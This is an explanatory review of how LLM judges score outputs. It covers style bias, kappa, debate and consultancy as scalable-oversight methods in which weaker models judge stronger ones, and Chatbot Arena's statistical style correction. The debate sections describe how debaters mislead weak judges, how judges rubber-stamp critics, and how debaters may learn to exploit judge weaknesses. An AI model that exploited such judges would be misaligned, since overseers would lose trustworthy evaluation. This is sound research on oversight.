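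Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose a judge and a person each choose between two conversations and pick each side half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and a kappa of 0.11 to 0.17 means they agree in 55.5% to 58.5% of cases.

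Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If both raters call 90% of conversations good, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. How good a judge's kappa is also depends on how well people agree with one another. If two human raters reached only 0.2 on the same conversations, a judge at 0.17 would agree with a human rater about as well as another person would.

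A low kappa alone isn't evidence of style bias, since a judge that answered at random would also have one. Samanta and colleagues therefore ran controlled tests, varying parts of the setup to see what affected the judges' responses. The judges could detect when a conversation had drifted far off topic, so content had some effect. But they preferred "assistant-style" utterances to natural dialogue, and the researchers concluded that the judges act as "style classifiers". A system that made every character talk like a helpful chatbot could score well with such a judge while failing at the task.

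*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports a related failure, in which LLM judges' scores did not reliably predict expert opinion on hundreds of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. The comparison used more than 36,000 human annotations of individual turns. The result suggests that the problem is not limited to one set of conversations, though it doesn't show that style is the cause.

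Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) found in *DialDefer* that LLMs judge identical content differently depending on whether the prompt asks if a statement is correct or if the speaker is correct. An LLM judge could therefore score a dialogue and a plain report differently even if both made the same claims in the same tone.

### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used better human ratings. It covered 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, averaging about 614 words. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from six automatic systems, including a speech generator built on the early language model GPT-2, IBM's Project Debater, and programs that strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

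Sternlicht and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to 23 language models. To test whether a model could stand in for a human rater, they took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 speeches in common, replaced one rater in each pair with the model and recalculated kappa. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly.

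Strong judges ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did, but they gave lower scores overall and much lower ones to the weak speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as the human raters did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average for those speeches. So an evaluator could trust such a judge's ranking and still be badly misled about how far apart two systems are.

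This difference also affects kappa, which depends on how often each rater uses each score. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B, even though the 70B model's ranking was closer to the average human ranking. This is probably because the 8B model's scores were distributed more like people's scores.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches of up to 600 words, two for each topic. Five judges, the best from each model family, all rated these speeches above the human experts' speeches. Some of the judges belonged to the GPT-4.1 series and may have favoured their own kind of writing. But Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also rated the GPT-4.1 speeches higher, so self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

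The comparison can't establish whether GPT-4.1 argued better, because the two groups of speeches also differ in presentation. The human speeches are transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote its speeches as text, in paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary. A transcript keeps the loose sentences of spoken language but loses the voice and timing that made them work when spoken. The crossed design described earlier would also need human arguments in written form and GPT-4.1's arguments in spoken form. An editor could produce these by turning the transcripts into organised prose and the GPT-4.1 speeches into something a person might say aloud.

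The judges' explanations suggest that form influenced their scores to some extent. Sternlicht and colleagues grouped the reasons that Llama-3.3-70B gave for its scores, and coherence and clarity came up most for GPT-4.1's speeches. They also name style bias as a possible cause of the high ratings. But a model's stated reasons may not be why it gave a score, and a coherent speech may also have better arguments.

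Some evidence suggests that the judges didn't reward only polish. Sternlicht and colleagues note that the GPT-2 speeches may flow better than speeches assembled from separate human arguments, though their arguments are weaker. Strong judges still marked the GPT-2 speeches down severely and were less harsh toward one of the assembled sources. But GPT-2 is a crude system, and the judges' agreement with people on its speeches doesn't guarantee agreement on GPT-4.1's, which no human rated.

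### When style is part of the grade

The objection that good presentation can be a real merit is stronger for speeches than for layout, because a speech is supposed to be well delivered. Sternlicht and colleagues list organisation, style and tone among the things a judge has to assess, and the raters scored the speech as a whole, so giving GPT-4.1 extra points for clear structure is not an error by that criterion.

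The objection is right about the criterion, but under that criterion high scores could show that GPT-4.1 wrote better speeches without showing much about whether its arguments were better. Even the claim about speeches needs to be checked against human ratings, because LLM judges may value orderly structure more than an audience does, as Soumik's results for markdown suggest.

Peer review is a harder test of the objection. Clear writing is a legitimate criterion there too, but the judges in the experiment by Li and colleagues scored presentation, soundness and contribution separately. If they were rewarding better writing only as better presentation, the presentation score should have changed most. Instead, changes in the overall score correlated mostly with changes in contribution and soundness. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5's rewrites and the standard prompt, the correlations were 0.75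 for contribution, 0.50 for soundness and 0.28 for presentation. Its presentation scores varied about as much as its contribution scores, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the low correlation.

Part of this penalty may be defensible. A paper that limits its claims to the settings it tested claims less, so a reviewer might fairly see a smaller contribution, and the penalty for narrow scope did fall mainly on contribution. But caution about novelty and evidence also lowered a paper's soundness score compared with the bolder version, and a cautious claim should be at least as sound as a bold one based on the same results. Human referees may make the same mistake, but the experiment tested only AI reviewers.

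Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They suggested scoring each quality separately, which significantly improved LLM evaluation, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. Separate scores make it clear which quality the evaluator wants to measure, but they can't isolate substance if confident wording also raises the scores for soundness and contribution, as it did in the peer-review experiment.

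In the group conversations, judges should assess how the characters speak, because the characters should sound like different people. This makes the judges' preference for assistant-style speech a worse problem, since that style doesn't suit the task. The objection can excuse a judge for responding to style only if the judge prefers styles that suit the task.

### Which qualities predict a judge's choice

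To study what different LLM judges value, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 judges compare them. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, the answer that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness, empathy and detail.

Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other plan more insightful. Overall, pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

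That figure measures agreement between judges, not whether their attribute judgments are correct. It also leaves out two judges with severe position bias and every comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. With the two judges included, agreement is 83.6%. Agreement on substance is weaker than the average. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness.

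To estimate what each judge values, Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts its overall choice from its attribute judgments:

$$\Pr(\text{judge chooses } A) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ records which answer has more of one attribute, each $w$ is that attribute's weight, $b$ allows for a general lean toward one side, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Cao and colleagues fitted the weights on separate halves of the data and found them stable, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The weights varied more between judges, with an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

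These weights may reflect content as well as style, because nobody rewrote an answer to make it more empathetic while keeping its content fixed, and empathetic answers may also contain better advice. A judge that often misjudges correctness could also show a low weight for it, because a noisy measurement predicts less well. The weak agreement on factual accuracy makes this plausible. The weights are still a good guide to which attributes deserve a controlled test like the peer-review experiment.

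Cao and colleagues also replaced the judges' own weights with weights fitted to each source's reference labels, which record the preferred answer. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of this gain could come from fitting preferences specific to a particular dataset. The preferred answers tended to be the more verbose ones in one source, Nectar, and the less verbose ones in another, PPE Best-of-K. Reweighting could therefore strengthen or weaken a preference for length, depending on which labels the evaluator uses.

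## Debate transcripts compared with one-sided argument

In an AI debate, two language models argue and a judge decides which answer or claim is right. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. Researchers study both as methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor. The judge in these experiments is often a weaker LLM. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than constructing one, so that an opponent can expose errors a lone advocate would leave hidden.

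Whether debate works better depends on the task and on what it is compared with. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they randomly assigned the consultant to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also beat a judge answering alone on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, but results for that comparison were mixed on other tasks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of reading task and let the debaters present verified quotations. This kind of debate gives the judge facts it didn't have, so it changes the substance of what the judge sees.

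A debate transcript also differs from a consultancy transcript in presentation. It has a second voice, more text, and debate markers such as speaker labels, rounds, rebuttals and concessions. Any of these could affect the verdict independently of the arguments. An answer that survives two rounds of objections may look well tested even if the objections missed its real flaw. A judge might also reject a good answer just because someone disputed it.

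### What each control removes

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published experiments that separate some of these differences. A stronger model proposed solutions and a weaker one judged whether they were correct. They paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as its judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The tasks were Python problems from BigCodeBench+, their corrected version of an existing benchmark, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. Both have answers that a program can check. The judge saw each task in one of seven formats:

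- In dual debate, two models each propose a solution and argue about both.
- In single debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic discusses it with the proposer.
- In dual consultancy, two models each propose and defend a solution without interacting.
- In single consultancy, one model proposes and defends a solution.
- In two no-transcript formats, the judge sees only the bare solutions, either one or two.
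- In direct question answering, the judge solves the task itself.

Each debate had two rounds of speeches. The speakers wrote at the same time within a round, so nobody could answer a speech until the second round. Speakers chose their own positions, and the judge could accept or reject both solutions.

Dual consultancy is a matched-speech control, a comparison condition with the same number, order and length of speeches as the debate. The match is imperfect because a reply to an opponent may run longer than a plain defence, but in both formats two speakers defend two solutions. Single consultancy is a looser control for single debate because it lacks the critic.

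The value of the dual control is clearest in the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. These are the rates for the GPT-5 models on the coding tasks:

| What the judge reads | False-positive rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two bare solutions | 30% | – |
| The solutions and two separate defences (dual consultancy) | 39% | 9 points |
| The solutions and a debate (dual debate) | 90% | 51 points |

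The dual consultancy control indicates that most of the 60-point rise came from the interaction, rather than from extra text or a second voice. In rounds where both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after dual consultancy and 11% after dual debate.

Elasky and Nakasako also counted how often the speeches changed the judge's verdict on the bare solutions. Dual consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts, and dual debate changed 21%. Of the changes under dual debate, 76% made the verdict less accurate, so about 16 verdicts in 100 got worse and at most 5 got better. These figures appear in a discussion of the GPT-5 models on coding tasks, but Elasky and Nakasako don't name the subset they cover. Both solutions were correct in 82% of those coding rounds, which leaves only 18 in 100 where the judge could accept a wrong one, and the judge already accepted 30% of wrong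 solutions without any speeches. If the harmful changes were mostly false acceptances, the figures probably come from a harder subset of the coding rounds.

Debate had lower verdict accuracy than its matching consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions tested, tied in four and had higher accuracy in one. The conditions combine two datasets, two model families, single or dual proposers, and one or four candidate speeches. With dual proposers, where consultancy is a closer control for debate, debate did significantly worse in six of eight comparisons and showed no effect in the other two.

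The solutions alone did as well as or better than the full transcripts in nearly every condition. So when a format outperformed direct question answering, the benefit came from seeing a stronger model's solution, and the speeches added no measurable benefit.

Debate beat consultancy only on ARC-AGI, in single debate between GPT-5 models that wrote four candidate speeches and submitted the one with the highest score. This selection raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The number of speakers and rounds stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the speeches' content or presentation. On the coding tasks, selection raised accuracy about two percentage points more for single consultancy than for single debate.

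Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That would be an effect of presentation, but interaction also changes the arguments, and dual consultancy can't separate the two effects. One could test the explanation by rewriting each debate as two continuous statements that keep every argument but drop the labels and the back-and-forth. The form would be responsible if the false-positive rate fell from near 90% toward 39%, and the arguments would be if it stayed where it was.

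### When the answer key is wrong

Another problem with the 90% figure is that some of the "wrong" solutions may have been right. A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), attributes the high rate to errors in the task descriptions and tests. Before the February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 original tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. The later review flagged 646 tasks, so the first clean-up probably missed many.

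One task asked for a series of values covering a range of dates and stated that both the first and last dates count. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten. The judge accepted both solutions, but both failed the test. The scoring would count these acceptances as two false positives, although the judge had read the task correctly.

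Faulty tests raise the false-positive rate in every format, so they alone can't explain why it was 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. They could explain part of the gap if debaters who examined each other's code helped the judge recognise valid solutions that the tests rejected. Some of the false positives after debate would then be correct judgments marked as errors. Elasky and colleagues give examples but don't estimate how much of the gap would remain with correct labels, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about debate or its presentation. The ARC-AGI results don't depend on these tests, and there too the bare solutions matched the best format with speeches.

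### A critic instead of a rival

In the later experiments of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal dropped dual debate because debaters have little reason to engage with each other when the judge assesses them only on their own answers. They used single debate instead, in which a critic can agree or disagree with the proposer. The paper covers 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. A June 2026 update added mathematics problems.

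The study compared four formats: the solution alone, consultancy, the solution with one critique, and full debate. On code and logic, all four formats used the same solution, so any difference between them comes from the text that follows the solution.

To score the judge, they used macro-F1, which is less forgiving than accuracy toward a judge that accepts nearly everything. For solutions the judge calls correct, precision $P$ is the share that really are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of all correct solutions that the judge accepts. These combine into

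$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A second $F_1$ measures the rejection of wrong solutions in the same way, and macro-$F_1$ is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-$F_1$ of 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Bare solution | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
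| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
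| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 6 to 16 points. In the other three, debate did little or no better, and any difference could be due to chance.

Some of debate's gains over consultancy disappear when the bare solution is the baseline. For gpt-oss on maths, debate scored 0.746 against 0.682 for consultancy, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw no speeches. Consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate left it about the same. Without the bare-solution control, debate would have appeared to improve the score by 6 points. The gains on logic, and on code with the larger Qwen models, are more convincing because debate beat the bare solution there by 15 to 19 points.

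Most of debate's benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, the opposite of the February result. With the Gemini pair, false acceptances made up 18.3% of all verdicts after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The later experiments also had stronger judges, harder tasks, cleaner labels and a critic instead of a rival, so the reversal could have several causes.

Little of debate's advantage in macro-F1 comes from how evenly the judge split its verdicts. A commenter on the post had objected that macro-F1 tends to favour a more even split, which could help debate even if the judge were guessing. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated what random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would score. On code with the larger Qwen models, guessing would give 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about 1 point compared with the 14 they observed. Plain accuracy also rose by 2.5 to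 10.9 points in all five rows where debate helped.

The judge's prompt explains more of debate's advantage. The original prompt for code told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and two related instructions, the larger Qwen pair's score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score for debate barely changed. Debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7.3, so nearly half of it came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing one-sided argument. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model returned more verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read.

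A stronger judge also gained less from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts with the simpler prompt, the gap was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Debate helped the pairs with more capable judges, but it helps most when the judge can follow a criticism it would not have found alone.

### What rebuttals and extra voices add

Full debate adds rebuttals and further rounds to a single critique, so comparing the two formats tests whether those additions affect the verdict. On code and logic, judges in the three pairs where debate helped reached the same verdict with both formats in 94% to 99% of cases. This is good evidence that rebuttals and extra rounds did not sway these judges. Weaker judges may be more easily swayed. On maths, the smaller Qwen pair scored 0.625 with one critique and 0.575 after a full debate.

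Rebuttals could still be useful when debaters are trying to win. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, debaters generate several speeches and keep the one that does best with the judge. An evaluator can learn about training from this selection, because a model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training. Longer debates were more robust to that kind of exploitation.

Even a single critique adds a second speaker, so Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second speaker helps without critiquing the first. They ran double consultancy on code, in which two consultants each solve the problem and defend their own solution. Compared with one consultant, the larger Qwen pair's score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and the smaller pair's fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Debate scored 0.833 with the larger pair, so adding a second advocate helped far less than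 adding a critic.

However, double consultancy is only a partial match for this form of debate, because the second consultant discusses a different solution, while a critic discusses the same one. A closer control would add a speech about the same solution, as long and confident as the critic's, from a model that had not checked the solution. If the judge still improved, the improvement would be due to the format.

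The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs came close to this on code, because their critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their transcripts had all the visible features of a debate, but the judges gained nothing from them. The comparison is confounded, since these judges also differed from the ones that benefited, but it suggests that the useful part of a debate is what the critic finds.

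### Testimony or a claim to check

A critic's finding helps only if the judge uses it well. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and label whether each judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from debate did so in at least 78% of cases in every format. The other two checked much less once a critic had spoken:

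| Judge on code | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that these judges treated the critic's speech as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. No human checked the labels, and each rate comes from only 51 to 89 transcripts. But sampling error can't explain a fall from 82% to 16%, and a labeller that was always too strict or too lenient would have skewed the rates for all formats.

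In one transcript, the critic correctly objected that a program failed on input 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table falsely claiming that the code had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, then accepted the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99. So a weak judge can produce what looks like a check without engaging with the code or the objection.

The opposite failure is to follow the critic too closely. For Qwen3.5-35B, one of the judges that benefited, recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Cases that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge as well, which would lower recall even if the critic had no influence. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the same judge almost always did its own checking,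 though a judge may write out a check and still be guided by the conclusion it has just read.

To measure how much a judge relies on the critic, an evaluator could reverse the critic's stated stance and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. A judge that checks the solution itself should rarely change its verdict. Reliance on the critic would also be a concern in debate tools that give feedback on papers, where no test suite can settle whether an objection is right.

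### Speech mirroring

Debaters can also make a claim look better supported by repeating it. Speech mirroring has no settled definition, but here it means that one speech repeats the wording or form of another speech or of the prompt. Linguists study a related behaviour called accommodation, in which people adjust how they speak to suit their listener.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether language models do something similar. They took conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had 16 models take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. They then compared each model's reply with the preceding turn on length, function words such as pronouns and articles, shared names and new vocabulary. For length, they used

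$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two turns. A 12-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.91, and a 30-word reply scores 0.5. The original human replies and randomly chosen utterances served as two baselines.

Models matched the preceding turn's length more closely than random utterances did in 81% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly more closely than human replies did in 62.5%. In 79%, they reused more of the preceding turn's vocabulary than people did. Instruction-tuned models generally matched the preceding turn less closely than models without that tuning, but they repeated more names from it than people did.

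Blevins and colleagues suspect that models learn to match a conversation's style from training on complete documents, where one passage usually continues the style of the last. They studied ordinary conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so larger models in a debate might behave differently. They also cite Kandra and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4o's sentence structure became more like its partner's when two LLM agents talked.

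Repetition can look like added support because two people who reach a conclusion independently provide more evidence than one. Suppose a speaker's independent agreement with a claim triples the odds that it is true. Two independent speakers would then raise the odds ninefold, but if the second speaker took the claim from the first, the odds would only triple. The judge would see two speakers agreeing in either case. A judge that counts mentions might treat repetitions as separate findings, as in the invented debate report that mentioned three problems seven times.

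Debaters can copy each other's reasoning as well as their wording. In the logic experiments, critics often adopted the proposer's rule for a puzzle and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the examples. The Opus 4.6 critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions, most often for this reason. In those cases, the judge saw a second speaker confirm the answer, but the critic's agreement provided little independent evidence.

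Neither Blevins and colleagues nor the debate experiments measure whether mirrored wording changes a judge's verdict. A direct test could start with a transcript in which one speaker makes a claim and the other says nothing about it. The experimenter would then add a sentence to the second speech that repeats the claim in the same words, repeats it in new words, or makes an irrelevant remark of equal length, to control for the extra text. If both kinds of repetition scored higher than the irrelevant remark, it would mean that the judge treats a repeated claim as better supported. Any further increase from identical wording would be an effect of mirroring itself.

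*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It told judges that most people preferred one of two answers, and single judges changed their verdict in 22% to 31% of pairs. This suggests that apparent agreement can influence a judge, but some of these changes might have happened on a rerun without the added statement. A stated majority is also a much more explicit cue than a repeated phrase.

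### When the judges debate

Ma and colleagues mainly studied whether judges become less biased when they debate the verdict among themselves. In their setup, a judge scores two answers and explains its scores. A critic then responds with its own assessment, and the prompt encourages it to disagree. The judge can revise its scores after each of three rounds, and its final scores decide the verdict.

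They ran this on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from another dataset, using four models in nine combinations of judge and critic. For each bias, they changed the prompt in a way that should not affect the verdict and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers, lengthened one, added the claim about majority opinion, or told the judge to reason through the task first. The table shows these rates on MT-Bench for each judge alone and after one round with a copy of itself as critic.

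| Judge | Order swapped | One answer lengthened | Majority claim added | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 → 0.715 | 0.746 → 0.687 | 0.748 → 0.721 | 0.883 → 0.758 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.814 → 0.773 | 0.720 → 0.665 | 0.783 → 0.756 | 0.821 → 0.692 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 → 0.667 | 0.716 → 0.637 | 0.746 → 0.667 | 0.835 → 0.731 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.772 → 0.696 | 0.736 → 0.654 | 0.728 → 0.687 | 0.795 → 0.723 |

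Consistency fell after the first round for every combination and every bias, on both datasets. It did not change significantly in later rounds. Ma and colleagues describe this as debate amplifying the judges' biases.

The measure can't fully support that description, because it counts changes in either direction. When the experimenter lengthens one answer, a judge that switches to the shorter answer loses as much consistency as one that switches to the longer answer. A critic that pushes for a different verdict could also make the judge less stable in general, which would lower all four rates. Lukassen and colleagues accounted for this instability by subtracting the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Without that step, the results show that debate made verdicts more fragile, but not how much of the fragility is bias.

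Ma and colleagues also tried a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent judgments and picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini was the meta-judge on the second dataset and wrote its own verdict from four judgments, consistency after swapping the answers rose from 0.793 to 0.854. Several opinions therefore did little harm when the judges didn't respond to one another, much as dual consultancy changed few verdicts in the February experiments.

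The critic's own bias may explain part of the drop in consistency after debate. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 0.793 when it judged alone and 0.667 after one round of debate with a copy of itself. Ma and colleagues then replaced the copy with a critic whose internals they had modified so that answer order could not affect it. With this critic, consistency was 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. Evaluators who use debate should therefore test the critic for bias as well as the judge.

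## Chatbot Arena's statistical correction for style

An evaluator can also correct the scores afterwards, without changing the outputs or the judge. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes come from people, but the same method works on an LLM judge's verdicts because the correction needs only a record of which answer beat which.

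Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single number for its strength, written $\beta$. The probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under this model, the logarithm of the odds is $\beta_A - \beta_B$. A gap of 0 means an even match, and a gap of 0.405 means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% win rate. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

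LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from the group that ran the site at the time, extended the model with a term for each style feature:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to that feature. The features are the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its counts of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The program estimates the models' strengths, $\beta$, and the weights together from the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone, as if both answers in each comparison had the same style.

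A gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones, so LMSYS divides each difference by the sum:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the weights of different features are comparable.

### How the correction can reverse a ranking

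Suppose users compare models A and B 1,000 times, and A usually writes the longer answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use only one style feature, $z$, which is 1 when A's answer is longer and 0 when the lengths match.

| | Comparisons | Wins for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Equal length | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

The plain Bradley-Terry model uses only the bottom row and puts A ahead by $\ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24$. The extended model uses the other two rows. When the answers are equally long, the style term is zero, so the strength gap is $\ln(0.40/0.60) = -0.405$ and the extended model ranks B first. When A's answer is longer, the log-odds are $+0.405$, so the weight on length is $0.405 - (-0.405) = 0.81$.

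The corrected result depends heavily on the 200 comparisons at equal length. With that many, A's 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only 20, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to tell which model is stronger. A real leaderboard has more data for the correction, because all the models share the same style weights and each pair of models helps to estimate them.

Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from style bias when every output exists in only one presentation. Style control separates them by assuming that each model has one strength for all its answers. In the example, it assumes that A's long answers are no better than its short ones, and so attributes any difference in their win rates to length.

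### What changed on the leaderboard

In 2024, the correction changed the ranks of several well-known models. The table lists each model's rank before and after. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Plain ranking | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
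| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that were tied for sixth place before the correction ranked between fourth and eighteenth after it, while a version of GPT-4o stayed in first. The post's opening lists Llama 3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its table shows the model in sixth place both before and after the correction. On the harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first.

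These shifts show that style affected the old ranking, but LMSYS had no independent measure of substance with which to check whether the new one is more accurate. The post mentions that Claude's old rank seemed too low to people who used it, which is a reason to suspect the old ranking but doesn't establish that the correction fixed it.

Length had by far the largest fitted weight:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
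|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown features only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means one extra unit of normalised length raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 56%. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length enters the regression, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list weight had included part of length's effect. Each weight therefore describes a feature's contribution given the other features in the regression, and leaving one feature out can inflate the weights on the rest.

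In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to Arena's four style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression.

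Style control remains part of the site's method. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses Bradley-Terry partly because such features are easy to add. Arena has published its ranking code, including the extension for style. In July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the style weights as fairly stable over time. But style had different effects on the leaderboard for models that search the web, so that leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

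In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun counting votes from ordinary chats in which the site occasionally inserted a comparison. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The company term may also remove some real quality, since LMArena had found that Gemini models won more often when they continued a conversation with another Gemini model.

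### The same regression for an LLM judge

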